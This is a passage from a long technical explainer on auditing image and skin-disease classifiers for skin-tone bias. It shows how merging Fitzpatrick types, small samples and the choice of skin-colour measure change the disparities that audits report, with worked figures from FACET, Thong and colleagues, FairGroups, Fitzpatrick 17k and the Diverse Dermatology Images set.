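Merging types V and VI can hide more of the difference between them than unreliable labels do. Suppose labellers mistake a fifth of the type V people in the parliamentary benchmark for type VI, and a fifth of the type VI people for type V. The imaginary classifier's true error rates of 15% for type V and 25% for type VI would then appear as 17.5% and 23.4%. These labelling errors hide about 4 of the 10 percentage points between the two types, whereas merging hides all 10. Correcting for label error doesn't require reducing the scale to two groups either. *Fair Classification with Noisy Protected Attributes* (2020) describes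 a method that handles group labels with more than two values.

### What small groups cannot show

Sample size is a stronger argument for merging. IJB-A has only ten people of type V. If a classifier got all ten right, its measured error rate would be 0%, but a classifier with a true error rate of 31% would still get ten in a row right about 2.5% of the time. By the usual standard of a 95% confidence interval, no errors in ten faces is therefore compatible with a true rate of up to about 31%. Larger groups narrow the range:

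| Group in IJB-A | People | Highest plausible error rate after no errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Type V | 10 | 31% |
| Type VI | 29 | 12% |
| Type IV | 63 | 6% |
| All darker types | 102 | 4% |

The last row shows why merging is attractive. Finding no errors among all 102 people is useful evidence about the group as a whole, but ten people are too few for an error-free result to tell us much about type V.

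In Buolamwini's thesis, only 23 people from the three Nordic parliaments are in the darker group. The error rate gap between darker and lighter people was smaller there than in Africa for IBM, and it reversed for the other three classifiers. Face++ made no errors on the 23 darker people and had a 5.3% error rate on the lighter ones. Buolamwini attributes the reversal to the small number of darker people and relies on the pooled figures instead.

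That is sensible, but chance alone probably doesn't explain the Face++ result. Fifteen of the 23 were women, and Face++ misclassified 35.6% of darker women in the African parliaments. If the same rate applied to the Nordic women, the chance of no errors in 15 would be about one in 700. The Nordic women may have been closer to type IV than to type VI, or their portraits may have been better. Either way, the "darker" women of the two regions probably differed, and pooling them hides the difference.

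Small groups also distort any summary that compares the best and worst of several rates. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that such summaries come out too large on average. For the variance across groups they give an exact result:

expected variance of the measured rates = variance of the true rates + average sampling variance

Sampling variance is the spread that chance would produce in one group's rate if an auditor repeated the test with new people. Suppose a classifier has a true error rate of 5% on every type. If an auditor tested it on as many people of each type as IJB-A contains, chance alone would give the six measured rates a standard deviation of about 4.3 percentage points. In 40% of such tests, the classifier would make at least one error on the ten people of type V, giving that type a measured error rate of 10% or more.

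Lum and colleagues propose estimating the sampling variance and subtracting it. When they did this with a standard income dataset, differences between groups that had looked statistically significant no longer were. The slides in *Artificial Intelligence/Operations Research Workshop 2 Report Out* (2023) note that the amount of distortion varies with the grouping, so summaries from different groupings cannot be compared fairly. The 24-point difference between the worst and best skin types in the imaginary example is exact because the rates are invented. A difference measured from real data would be too large on average, and sampling error would account for part of the amount by which it exceeded a two-group gap.

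The distortion arises because the auditor picks the extremes after seeing the results. A comparison fixed in advance, such as type VI minus type II, is noisy but right on average. The usual two-group gap is also right on average.

An auditor who wants the imaginary classifier's error rate on a single darker type in IJB-A can use only the people of that type or use the merged darker rate. The first estimate is noisy because the group is small, and the second can be distorted by the other types in the merged group. The table compares how far each estimate typically is from the true rate, counting both chance and any systematic difference (the root mean square error).

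| Type | True rate | Using that type alone | Using the merged rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IV | 5% | 2.7 points | 7.3 points |
| V | 15% | 11.3 points | 4.5 points |
| VI | 25% | 8.0 points | 13.7 points |

The merged rate is the better estimate for type V, which has very few people and a true rate close to the group's average. For type VI, the rate from its own 29 people is a better estimate than the merged rate from 102 people, most of whom are another type. Merging helps when the types in a group have similar error rates, but an auditor usually can't know whether they do without first looking at them separately.

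Small samples are a reason not to read six separate rates literally, but splitting people into two groups is only one alternative. Cohen, MacCallum and colleagues, and Royston and colleagues measure what is lost by splitting by comparing it with fitting a trend through everyone's original score. A straight trend uses every person in the test set and produces one number, as the gap does, so small groups are not a problem. For Fitzpatrick types, however, someone must decide how far apart the types are, and a straight line would miss errors that peak in the middle.

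MacCallum and colleagues allow a few exceptions. One that could apply here is when a scale has two distinct underlying groups of people, with a clear point dividing them. They insist that researchers show this with a suitable analysis rather than assume it. For image classifiers, that would mean showing that people of types I to III are alike, that people of types IV to VI are alike, and that the two groups differ.

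### Unfairness hidden in subgroups

In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) imagine a population divided equally among Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and a classifier that accepts all the Black men and white women and rejects everyone else. Because it accepts half of each race and half of each gender, anyone who checks race and gender separately will find it fair, even though it rejects every Black woman and every white man. They call this fairness gerrymandering and note that it can happen by accident.

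Their example combines two attributes, whereas the two-group split merges values of a single attribute, but in both cases equal averages for large groups place no limit on the differences inside them. Kearns and colleagues found similar violations when they applied standard machine learning methods to real data. According to the survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), later experiments showed that common methods for making classifiers fair often equalise results for each attribute alone but leave substantial disparities for combinations of attributes.

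Six Fitzpatrick types and two genders make only twelve groups, which an auditor can list before the test. This avoids the two problems that make checking every possible subgroup unworkable. The number of combinations grows exponentially as attributes are added, and any imperfect classifier is unfair to the subgroup made up of the people it got wrong.

Kearns and colleagues account for small groups by multiplying the difference between a subgroup's rate and the overall rate by the subgroup's share of the population, and requiring the product to stay below a chosen limit. Their definitions concern acceptance rates and false positives, but the rule works equally well for error rates. The first imaginary classifier fails a quarter of type VI people on both the parliamentary benchmark and Adience. The weighted difference for type VI is 3.7 points on the parliamentary benchmark but only 0.3 on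 Adience, where 29 of 2,194 people are of that type.

With a limit of one point, each individual type on Adience would pass this test, but the merged darker group would fail with a score of 1.05. An auditor who tested only individual types would miss the disparity in the merged group. Testing only the merged group would hide the fact that the classifier fails on type VI five times as often as on type IV.

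## What finer measures show in face data

How much information is lost by splitting skin types into two groups depends on how a system's errors vary with skin colour. Errors may rise steadily from light skin to dark, jump only at the dark end, peak in the middle, or follow some aspect of skin colour other than lightness. Several teams have measured skin tone finely enough, in pictures of faces and whole people, to distinguish these patterns.

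### Person detection on ten skin tones

*FACET* (Gustafson, Rolland and colleagues at Meta, 2023) introduced a test set of 32,000 photographs showing 50,000 people. Three annotators labelled each person's skin, each choosing at least two neighbouring shades on the ten-shade Monk scale. The team then measured the recall (the share of people found) of Faster R-CNN, a standard object detector, using the same overlap thresholds as the pedestrian audits.

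| Monk shade | People with this label | Recall, 50% overlap | Recall, 75% overlap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (lightest) | 5,000 | 98.4% | 85.0% |
| 2 | 20,000 | 98.3% | 84.0% |
| 3 | 26,000 | 98.3% | 83.5% |
| 4 | 27,000 | 98.1% | 83.0% |
| 5 | 22,000 | 98.2% | 82.6% |
| 6 | 16,000 | 98.3% | 82.5% |
| 7 | 9,000 | 98.2% | 82.2% |
| 8 | 5,000 | 98.0% | 82.5% |
| 9 | 3,000 | 97.3% | 81.1% |
| 10 (darkest) | 1,000 | 96.5% | 80.4% |

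At 75% overlap, recall falls almost steadily as skin gets darker. At 50% overlap, it stays flat up to shade 8 and then drops, so the detector misses 3.5% of people with the darkest shade and at most 2% of those with any of the first eight shades.

A rough calculation from the table shows what the Meta team would have found if it had merged the shades into two groups. With shades 1 to 5 as "lighter" and 6 to 10 as "darker", the gap between the groups is about 1.1 points at 75% overlap and about 0.1 at 50%. The gaps between the two ends of the full scale are 4.6 and 1.9 points. Nearly half of the darker group's labels are shade 6, and only about an eighth are shades 9 and 10 combined. Wilson and colleagues and Li and colleagues also found almost no gap for pedestrians at 50% overlap, but their data had only two skin groups, so they could not have noticed extra misses confined to the darkest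 skin.

The labels probably blur the differences between shades, because each person counts under several of them. Annotators gave no shade to 37% of the people. Even careful labellers find ten shades hard to tell apart. In *Skin Tone in the Wild*, Matias, Lobo and colleagues (2026) had three annotators label 1,000 people on the Monk scale. The annotators agreed on the exact shade 38.8% of the time and to within one step 88% of the time.

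A second detector, DETR, shows a similar decline. Its recall, averaged over overlap thresholds from 50% to 95%, falls from 85.4% for shade 1 to 82.8% for shade 10, with a small rise at shade 8.

Gustafson and colleagues also compared shades 1 to 3 with shades 8 to 10 among people with the same type of hair. At 75% overlap, Faster R-CNN found 87.3% of lighter-skinned and 80.9% of darker-skinned people with coily hair. Among bald people, it found 87.8% of those with lighter skin and 77.5% of those with darker skin. Among people with straight hair, it did slightly better on darker skin, 85.6% against 84.8%. Skin tone alone therefore doesn't account for the decline, although some of these groups are small. The whole test set has only 458 people with coily hair.

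### Errors that do not rise steadily

Deepfake detectors follow a different pattern. The table shows the log loss (lower is better) for each Fitzpatrick type for the five detectors that Hazirbas and colleagues tested on Casual Conversations.

| Detector | I | II | III | IV | V | VI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Selim Seferbekov | 0.147 | 0.180 | 0.173 | 0.148 | 0.208 | 0.265 |
| WM | 0.110 | 0.176 | 0.175 | 0.146 | 0.183 | 0.202 |
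| NTechLab | 0.142 | 0.154 | 0.165 | 0.099 | 0.176 | 0.209 |
| Eighteen Years Old | 0.143 | 0.179 | 0.204 | 0.144 | 0.177 | 0.209 |
| The Medics | 0.164 | 0.218 | 0.226 | 0.189 | 0.202 | 0.219 |

Hazirbas and colleagues write that the loss increases dramatically on darker skin. For every detector, it does increase from type IV to type VI, but it falls from type III to type IV, where the usual cut between lighter and darker groups is made. All five detectors ran on the same videos, so the low loss on type IV could come from something particular to those recordings.

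The same paper tested three programs that guess a person's age group, and each has its own pattern:

- **LMTCNN** has a precision (the share of its answers that are right) of 41.8% to 42.8% for types I to V, then 38.0% for type VI.
- **LightFace** does worst on the lightest skin, with 46.5% for type I and 52.6% to 55.8% for the rest.
- **Levi and Hassner's classifier** drops from 40.8% for type III to 36.5% for type IV and stays near that level, so the usual cut suits it well.

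An auditor could not have known in advance which of the three would suit a cut between III and IV.

Face verification, which means deciding whether two photographs show the same person, also gives mixed results. *An Experimental Evaluation of Covariates Effects on Unconstrained Face Verification* (2018) used six skin tone classes on two US government benchmarks. On IJB-B, accuracy generally fell as skin got darker, but the darkest class did better than classes 2 to 5. On IJB-C, class 1 was easiest, class 5 was hardest and the other four were close together. Putting classes 4 to 6 in one group would combine the hardest class with one of the easier ones. According to the paper, the skin tone labels are too ambiguous to settle which skin tone is easiest to verify.

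In some tasks, error does rise steadily from lighter to darker skin. *True to Tone?* (2026) examined software that turns photographs into virtual humans and compared the skin colour of the result with the original. The median error in individual typology angle (ITA) increased across six classes from light to dark. Even with the best of four methods for extracting the colour, the median error for the darkest class was about 37°. Comparing only a lighter and a darker group would still show that error is higher for darker skin, but it would average the darkest class with others that have smaller errors.

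Nature Asia's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark, more than 10,000 images that Sony AI gathered with people's consent. In *FHIBE*, a post about the project, the developers report that models tended to do better on lighter skin, but results varied by model and task.

### Redder and yellower skin

Most of these scales run only from light to dark. Thong and colleagues, at Sony AI and the University of Tokyo, also measured hue, or where skin lies between red and yellow. Their program finds the skin pixels in a picture, sorts them into five clusters and keeps the three lightest, which removes most shadow and facial hair. It then calculates lightness (L*) and hue angle. When the team artificially changed the lighting on a face, lightness shifted by up to 6 points while hue stayed stable.

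For most of their analysis, Thong and colleagues then split each measure into two groups, lightness at 60 and hue at 55°. Their criticism of the light-to-dark scale therefore still relies on a two-group split of lightness. The lightness cutoff is also awkward because it would divide type III roughly in half, since the type III women in Sommers and colleagues' measurements had an average lightness of 60.3.

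The table gives the makeup of two widely used face collections, CelebAMask-HQ with 30,000 pictures and FFHQ with 70,000.

| Skin in the picture | CelebAMask-HQ | FFHQ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Light and red | 47.0% | 52.8% |
| Light and yellow | 27.5% | 13.4% |
| Dark and red | 19.3% | 29.1% |
| Dark and yellow | 6.3% | 4.7% |

A "red" label here describes the picture as much as the person. Sommers and colleagues took instrument readings on the inner arm and found average hue angles of 63° to 68° for all six Fitzpatrick types, which would make every type "yellow". Faces are usually redder than the inner arm, and lighting, make-up and the camera can all shift the hue further.

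People with similar skin lightness can differ in hue. In the Chicago Face Database, which was photographed in a controlled studio, lightness alone separates the Black sitters from the white ones. The Asian, Latino and white sitters have similar lightness, but the skin of most Asian sitters falls on the yellow side of the hue scale. A dataset of only Black and white people could therefore cover the whole range from light to dark and still lack the skin colours of many other people.

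Thong and colleagues used these photographs to test the program that cropped pictures for previews on Twitter. They gave it 22,500 pictures, each containing two of 739 faces, and rated the faces with the Elo system from chess, treating a face that stayed in the preview as the winner. The ratings imply a 60.7% preference for lighter over darker skin and a 58.3% preference for redder over yellower skin. Light-red faces rated highest and dark-yellow faces lowest, while the ratings of light-yellow and dark-red faces did not differ significantly. Measuring only lightness would have missed the preference for redder skin, which was nearly as strong as the preference for lighter skin. However, hue correlates with ethnicity in this database, so the program may have responded to facial features rather than hue.

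The results for face verification look more dramatic but are weaker evidence. The team tested three systems on 1,000 pairs of photographs.

| System | Light, red | Light, yellow | Dark, red | Dark, yellow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ArcFace | 96.1% | 94.8% | 92.6% | 96.8% |
| FaceNet | 95.6% | 93.3% | 93.2% | 95.2% |
| Dlib | 94.8% | 93.9% | 94.4% | 92.7% |

ArcFace's best and worst results are both on dark skin. When faces are grouped by lightness alone, its accuracy is 95.5% for light skin and 94.4% for dark skin, a gap of 1.1 points. Within the dark group, accuracy is 4.2 points lower for red skin than for yellow skin, but this reflects 12 errors in 161 pairs and 4 errors in 124 pairs, a difference that chance could easily produce. The paper also reports that all three systems do better on redder skin overall. ArcFace's results for the four groups imply the opposite, so the table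 probably has its two overall figures swapped.

The strongest evidence about hue comes from changing the skin colour of the same faces. Thong and colleagues used an image generator to make the skin in each CelebAMask-HQ picture lighter, darker, redder or yellower, then tested commercial programs on the new versions. Microsoft's smile detector correctly classified 80.8% of the people who were not smiling. This fell to 69.8% with redder skin and rose to 87.2% with yellower skin. The redder and yellower versions had the same lightness, so a light-to-dark scale could not have revealed the effect.

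Lightness mattered more for guessing gender, with darker skin reducing errors for men and increasing them for women. Amazon's program correctly classified 94.8% of the men before their skin colour was changed, 90.7% with lighter skin and 97.7% with darker skin. For women, the figures were 99.7%, 99.8% and 98.8%. Combining men and women would partly cancel these effects. The generator also sometimes altered the background or a person's gaze. To limit this problem, the team compared the recoloured faces with versions that the generator had reproduced without recolouring, instead of with the original photographs.

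### Facial expressions and the choice of colour measure

In *TrustSkin*, Cabanas, Pedro and Mery (2025) tested whether the way skin tone is measured changes an audit's result. They trained a small neural network to recognise eight facial expressions and tested it on 2,864 pictures from AffectNet, a collection of faces from the web. They sorted the faces into light, medium and dark groups twice, first by ITA and then by lightness and hue combined.

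The difference in recall between the best and worst groups was 0.091 with ITA and 0.106 with lightness and hue. For F1, a score that combines recall and precision, the differences were 0.050 and 0.080. Cabanas and colleagues conclude that ITA may overlook disparities affecting people with darker skin.

The detailed results do not support this conclusion. Averaged over the eight expressions, recall with the lightness and hue grouping is about 0.50 for dark skin, 0.41 for light and 0.39 for medium, so the reported gap of 0.106 favours the dark group. Averaged the same way, F1 scores differ by about 0.08 for ITA and 0.03 for lightness and hue, which reverses the order. For all eight expressions, the ITA scores for light skin match the network's overall scores to two decimal places, which suggests a copying error.

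The dark group would be too small in any case, with 52 faces, or fewer than seven per expression on average. From light to medium to dark, recall rises for anger (0.41, 0.44, 0.67) and falls for surprise (0.49, 0.41, 0.20). There is no consistent order across the two expressions, and there are too few faces to tell whether one exists.

### Searching for the groups that differ most

All these teams fixed their groups before looking at the results. Shilova, Malherbe and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Aware Grouping for Continuous Sensitive Variables*, use the results to choose the groups. Their method, FairGroups, applies to any system that gives a yes-or-no answer, and works as follows:

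1. Measure skin tone on a continuous scale, such as lightness, and divide the scale into many small intervals.
2. Choose the number of groups.
3. Try every way of joining neighbouring intervals into that many groups.
4. For each group, subtract the overall rate of "yes" answers from the group's own rate. A negative result is a deficit.
5. Square these differences, average them in proportion to the size of each group, and keep the division with the highest average.

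The quantity being maximised is the between-group variance:

score = Σ (share of people in group k) × (rate in group k − overall rate)²

With two groups, this reduces to p × (1 − p) × gap², as before. The value rises with the gap but is lower when the groups are very unequal in size, so the search will not usually pick out a few extreme cases. FairGroups recovered five known steps almost perfectly from 50,000 artificial data points.

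For the test on faces, the team trained a neural network on 84,602 photographs of women from CelebA, a collection of celebrity pictures. The network predicted whether annotators had labelled each woman "attractive". Both the labels and the predictions became steadily less favourable as skin got darker. The team then applied the same network and the divisions found on CelebA to 26,906 faces from FFHQ.

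| Measure and division | Groups | Score on CelebA | Score on FFHQ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lightness, cut at 60 | 2 | 0.045 | 0.071 |
| Lightness, FairGroups | 2 | 0.079 | 0.097 |
| Lightness and hue, cuts at 60 and 55° | 4 | 0.054 | 0.082 |
| Lightness and hue, FairGroups | 4 | 0.084 | 0.102 |
| ITA, standard Fitzpatrick bands | 6 | 0.078 | 0.079 |
| ITA, FairGroups | 6 | 0.092 | 0.090 |

With six groups, the search raised the CelebA score from 0.078 to 0.092. The two-group results, which appear only in an appendix, are more relevant to the lighter/darker split. With the usual cut at 60, both groups had rates close to the average, and Shilova and colleagues warn that an auditor could wrongly conclude that the network does not discriminate by skin colour. Moving that cut raised the score from 0.045 to 0.079. For this outcome, which changes steadily with skin tone, two groups with a well-placed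 cut scored about the same as the six standard bands, although the comparison is slightly uneven because one division uses lightness and the other ITA.

These scores are safe to use only for ranking the divisions. A true variance of 0.045 would require the two groups' rates to differ by at least 42 percentage points, so both could not be close to the average. The face results may be standard deviations instead, which would not change the ranking.

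The test with lightness and hue together found a disparity that the fixed cuts had hidden. Under the four-way division that Thong and colleagues used, only one group had a clear deficit, and a second had a rate close to the average. FairGroups drew different boundaries in the same part of the colour range and found a group of women whom the network called attractive about 20 percentage points less often than women overall. The result changed because the fixed cuts had grouped women with a large deficit together with women who had none.

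The network also amplified the annotators' bias against the darkest skin. For women with a skin lightness below 43, its predictions were less favourable than its training labels. A cut at 60 puts these women in the same group as women with much lighter skin.

Shilova and colleagues then corrected the network by adjusting its scores within each group to make the groups' score distributions more alike. They used the maximal correlation to measure how strongly the predictions still depended on ITA. This correlation is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if one fully determines the other.

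| Groups used for the correction | Accuracy | Correlation with ITA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No correction | 79.3% | 0.126 |
| Standard Fitzpatrick bands | 78.2% | 0.095 |
| K-means, a simpler clustering method | 78.3% | 0.065 |
| FairGroups | 78.1% | 0.039 |

Correcting by the standard bands removed about a quarter of the correlation, while correcting by the FairGroups division removed more than two thirds, with nearly the same loss of accuracy. A correction applied to a whole group cannot remove differences inside it, so this is evidence that the standard bands combine women whom the network treats differently. However, the variance score does not fully predict how much a correction will reduce the correlation. K-means scored 0.089 on CelebA, close to FairGroups' 0.092, but left a noticeably higher correlation.

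The "attractive" label limits what these results can show about fairness audits. It records annotators' opinions, and the team chose it only as an illustration because it is known to be biased. The scores also measure how often the network answers "yes" rather than how often it is wrong, so a steady decline in favourable answers does not mean that errors rise steadily.

The skin tone measurements come from a proprietary program and the team cannot release them, so other researchers can run the published code on their own data but cannot repeat the face results exactly. The main comparison is with six ITA bands, not two groups of Fitzpatrick types. The appendix does split lightness at 60, but that is not the same as dividing the Fitzpatrick types between III and IV.

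Searching for the largest disparity can also turn up one that is due to chance. On the data it searches, FairGroups will nearly always score at least as high as a fixed division, even if skin tone has no real effect. The risk is small with more than 80,000 pictures and only a few cuts. The six groups found on CelebA scored 0.090 on FFHQ, almost as high as the 0.093 from a fresh search there. But the same network made both sets of predictions, so this does not show that the cuts would suit another system. On a benchmark like IJB-A, with 102 darker people, the search could easily choose a cut that reflects a few unusual faces.

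## Skin disease classifiers, where the same data have been grouped in several ways

A skin disease classifier takes a photograph and returns the name of a disease, or classifies a growth as benign or malignant. Researchers have tested such classifiers on the same public image collections and split the results by individual Fitzpatrick type, into three groups, and into two. Their results show how the choice of groups affects reported accuracy.

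### Fitzpatrick 17k, one type at a time

Groh assembled Fitzpatrick 17k from two online atlases, DermaAmin (12,672 images) and Atlas Dermatologico (3,905). The 16,577 images show 114 skin conditions. Two to five workers at Scale AI chose a Fitzpatrick type for each image. The number of workers depended on how well they agreed and on their accuracy on 312 images that a dermatologist had labelled. The diagnoses come from the atlases, and it is not known whether biopsies confirmed them. A dermatologist who checked 504 images judged that 69.0% clearly showed the named condition and 3.4% had the wrong diagnosis.

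Of the images, 2,168 (13%) show skin of type V or VI. About 640 of these show type VI, and 25 of the 114 conditions have no type VI image. Type IV has about 2,780 images, so it would make up more than half of a merged group of types IV to VI.

Groh trained a neural network to identify which of 114 skin conditions an image showed. Random guessing would be right 0.9% of the time. He tested the network on a random sample of the collection, and also trained it on each atlas and tested it on the other. In *Investigating the Quality of DermaMNIST and Fitzpatrick17k Dermatological Image Datasets*, Abhishek, Jain and Hamarneh (2024) repeated the tests on a cleaned version of the collection with 11,394 images.

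| Type | Images (approx.) | Random sample | Random sample, cleaned | Atlas Dermatologico | DermaAmin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I | 2,960 | 15.8% | 21.7% | 40.1% | 6.6% |
| II | 4,810 | 16.9% | 21.1% | 27.7% | 8.6% |
| III | 3,310 | 22.2% | 23.7% | 25.3% | 13.7% |
| IV | 2,780 | 24.1% | 28.6% | 26.2% | 17.1% |
| V | 1,530 | 28.9% | 32.1% | 28.4% | 17.6% |
| VI | 640 | 15.5% | 26.0% | 25.7% | 14.9% |

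On Groh's random sample, accuracy rises from type I to type V, then falls by almost half at type VI. When the types are combined into two groups, weighted by number of images, accuracy is about 18% for lighter skin (types I to III) and 24% for darker skin (types IV to VI). The network then appears about six percentage points more accurate on darker skin, even though it was least accurate on type VI, the darkest.

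The low figure for type VI rests on about 150 test images and largely disappeared after Abhishek and colleagues cleaned the data. They found 1,425 pairs of nearly identical images, and in 803 of those pairs the two images had different skin type labels. In their rerun, type VI still scored below type V but above types I to III. They also retuned the training, so removing duplicates may not be the only reason for the change.

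The ranking of skin types by accuracy also depends on the atlas. Type I had the highest accuracy on Atlas Dermatologico and the lowest on DermaAmin. After cleaning, it still ranked first on Atlas Dermatologico, with 22.6%, and was second to last on DermaAmin.

Groh found a clearer pattern after training the network on only part of the scale. The network was less accurate on skin less like that in its training images. After training on types I and II, its accuracy was 15.9% for type III, 14.2% for type IV, 10.1% for type V and 9.0% for type VI. The largest drop was between IV and V, one step darker than the usual cut between III and IV. After training on types V and VI, accuracy fell from 12.9% for type IV to 4.4% for type I.

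Newer systems that combine images with text also differ in which skin type they do worst on. *Trustworthy and Fair SkinGPT-R1 for Democratizing Dermatological Reasoning across Diverse Ethnicities* (2025) compares several of them on the ten most common disease categories in Fitzpatrick 17k. SkinGPT-R1 scored lowest on type I, at 41.4%, while MedGemma 1.5 scored lowest on type VI, at 28.1%.

### Comparing only the ends of the scale

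*Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set* (Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues, 2022) introduced the Diverse Dermatology Images set, which contains 656 photographs of skin lesions from Stanford's clinics, each with a biopsy result. The team took skin types from the notes of in-person visits and checked them against the photographs, so these labels have a better basis than those in Fitzpatrick 17k.

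The set has 208 images of types I and II, 241 of types III and IV, and 207 of types V and VI. For each lesion on type V or VI skin, the team looked for one with the same diagnosis on type I or II skin. The two patients had to be of the same sex, within ten years of each other in age, and diagnosed in the same three-year period. The team kept the images of types III and IV it found during the search as an unmatched group outside its main comparison.

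The team tested three programs that separate malignant from benign lesions: ModelDerm, DeepDerm and one trained on HAM10000, a collection of magnified skin images. AUC is the chance that a program gives a random malignant lesion a higher score than a random benign one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Sensitivity is the share of malignant lesions that the program flags. The figures for types III and IV are estimates calculated from the published totals.

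| Program | AUC, I–II | AUC, V–VI | Sensitivity, I–II | Sensitivity, III–IV | Sensitivity, V–VI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ModelDerm | 0.64 | 0.55 | 41% | 48% | 12% |
| DeepDerm | 0.61 | 0.50 | 69% | 61% | 23% |
| HAM10000 program | 0.72 | 0.57 | 2% | 9% | 6% |

For ModelDerm and DeepDerm, sensitivity was about the same on types III and IV as on types I and II, but far lower on types V and VI. The HAM10000 program classified almost everything as benign at its preset threshold, so its sensitivity is of little use for comparing skin types, although it had the largest AUC gap.

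Splitting the scale between types III and IV would have made the disparity look smaller. The published figures do not separate these two types, but if half of the 74 malignant lesions in the middle group were type IV and the programs did equally well on both types, ModelDerm's sensitivity would be 44% for the lighter group and 28% for the darker group. That gap of 16 percentage points compares with 28 between the lightest and darkest of the original three groups. DeepDerm's gap would shrink from 46 points to 26. The split would also undo the matching by adding unmatched patients to both groups.

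Comparing only the lightest and darkest groups gives no result for the people in the middle, who make up more than a third of this set. It also still merges types V and VI. The sensitivity for the darkest group is based on 48 malignant lesions, and the data do not show how many of these were on type VI skin.

An earlier version of the study, *Disparities in Dermatology AI* (Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues, 2021), had the same images of types I–II and V–VI but only 25 of types III–IV. ModelDerm's AUC for the whole set was 0.60 in that version and 0.65 with the full set of type III–IV images. Its AUCs for types I–II and V–VI were the same in both versions, so adding people of medium skin tone improved the overall figure without any change in the program.

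Shah, Sankhe and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Skin Tone Label Granularity on the Performance and Fairness*, combined images from both collections and kept the same three groups. Their network, trained on equal numbers of images from each group, had an AUC of 0.83 for types I and II, 0.86 for III and IV, and 0.93 for V and VI, averaged over 20 runs. Daneshjou and colleagues found the reverse. But Shah's team kept a narrower range of diseases, and the malignant images from Fitzpatrick 17k showed only two kinds of skin cancer. The runs also all drew on the same 216 images of types V and VI.

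Shah and colleagues then merged groups in the training data. A network trained only on types I and II had an AUC of 0.87 for those types, compared with 0.84 for one trained on a mixture of types I to IV. For types III and IV, training on the mixture instead of on those types alone lowered the AUC from 0.89 to 0.86, a difference that was not statistically significant. Each network was trained on 165 images, so the mixed one had fewer images of the group it was tested on. The experiment is therefore evidence about how to choose training images, and only indirectly about how to report errors.

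### Two groups and 108 darker images

A 2026 conference abstract by Parikh describes a classifier trained to separate benign from malignant growths in Fitzpatrick 17k. He grouped 4,320 images into types I to III and types IV to VI because so few were of types V and VI. The classifier was right on 78% of 432 test images. It did slightly better on the 108 images of darker skin than on the 324 of lighter skin, and its sensitivity differed by 0.006 between the groups. Parikh concludes that the model "demonstrates improved equity across skin tones".

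Groh's published counts allow an estimate of the skin types in the darker group. They include about 4,320 benign and malignant images with a known skin type, which matches Parikh's total. Among the darker images, about 62% are type IV, 28% type V and 10% type VI. If the 108 darker test images had the same mix, about 67 were type IV and 41 were type V or VI, including about 11 of type VI.

A result like Parikh's can occur even when accuracy differs widely within the darker group. If the classifier were right on 59 of the 67 type IV images (88%) and 27 of the other 41 (66%), its accuracy for the whole group would be 80%, slightly above the overall figure. The similar sensitivity is also weak evidence about type VI. By the same estimate, the test set had about six malignant lesions on type VI skin, so the classifier could have missed half of them with little effect on the darker group's sensitivity.

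Reporting types V and VI separately would not have resolved the question, because with 41 images the margin of error is about 12 points either way. The abstract supports a claim about darker skin as sampled in Fitzpatrick 17k, where it is mostly type IV, but gives almost no information about types V and VI, whose scarcity was the reason for merging.

*Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, a meta-analysis of 18 studies, uses the same two groups and finds that accuracy tended to be higher for types I to III. This does not necessarily contradict Parikh, because the darker groups may contain different mixes of types.

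### Skin tone as a continuous measure

Two 2025 papers from the University of Hull measure skin tone without relying on groups. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Skin Color Bias in Skin Lesion Classification* (Paxton, Aslansefat and colleagues, 2025), the team studied two collections of magnified skin images, HAM10000 and BCN20000. The method keeps the variation within each picture instead of averaging it away:

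1. Mask the lesion and any hair, then compute the individual typology angle (ITA) of every remaining pixel. Each image now has a distribution of angles.
2. Compare that distribution with a reference distribution, using the Wasserstein distance. This is the smallest average shift, in degrees, that would turn one distribution into the other. If every pixel's angle is 10° lower than in the reference, the distance is 10.
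3. Sort the images into bins by distance and count the classifier's correct answers in each bin, separately for benign and malignant lesions.
4. Fit a smooth, flexible curve (a Bayesian spline) to the counts. It estimates the chance of a correct answer at each distance, with a range of uncertainty.

If p(z) is the chance of a correct answer at distance z, the disparity relative to the reference skin tone is

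disparity(z) = |p(z) − p(0)| / z

The curves rose and fell along the scale, and their shapes differed between benign and malignant lesions. The team also compared results for three groups and six, using four networks on each collection. With six groups instead of three, the average accuracy gap between the best and worst groups rose from 10.4 to 16.6 points, and the average sensitivity gap rose from 20.9 to 28.6 points.

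Part of that increase is probably arithmetic, since splitting merged groups can widen the gap between the best and worst accuracy but cannot narrow it, and accuracy varies more by chance in small groups. The comparison shows that the gap depends on the grouping, but not that the six-group figure is closer to the truth.

The other paper, *Mitigating Individual Skin Tone Bias in Skin Lesion Classification through Distribution-Aware Reweighting* (Paxton, Dehghani and colleagues, 2025), examines differences within a single type. It assigned types to HAM10000 images by ITA, and 1,585 of the 1,980 test images counted as type I. Within that type, images became sparse above 90°, and accuracy fell as ITA rose. The estimated drop between 60° and 120° was about 20% for one network, 12% for another and 10% for a third.

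Paxton and colleagues conclude that people with rare skin tones can get worse results even within a well-represented type. This is plausible, but the angles cast doubt on the evidence. The standard ITA formula cannot give more than 90°. A larger angle is possible only if a program measures around the full circle and the pixels have negative yellowness, so they are bluish. Healthy skin is rarely blue, so many of the images with angles above 90° probably have an unusual colour cast. The team acknowledges that the makers of HAM10000 adjusted its brightness and hue, which may have distorted the skin tones. The classifiers did worse on images with rare colours, but it is uncertain how closely those colours matched the patients' skin.

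The same test set also shows how merging groups can hide errors. One network, ResNet50, was right on 51 of 56 type IV images, 11 of 12 type V images and one of four type VI images. Its accuracy for types IV to VI together was 87.5%, compared with 85% for types I to III. Four images are too few to judge the network's accuracy on type VI, but the merged figure obscures the fact that it got three of them wrong.

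Both papers also use the measurements to change the training. One gives more weight to images at distances where the estimated accuracy is low, and the other to images with rare skin tones. Both methods generally reduced disparities more steadily than weighting by category, though not for every network.

### A separate threshold for each type

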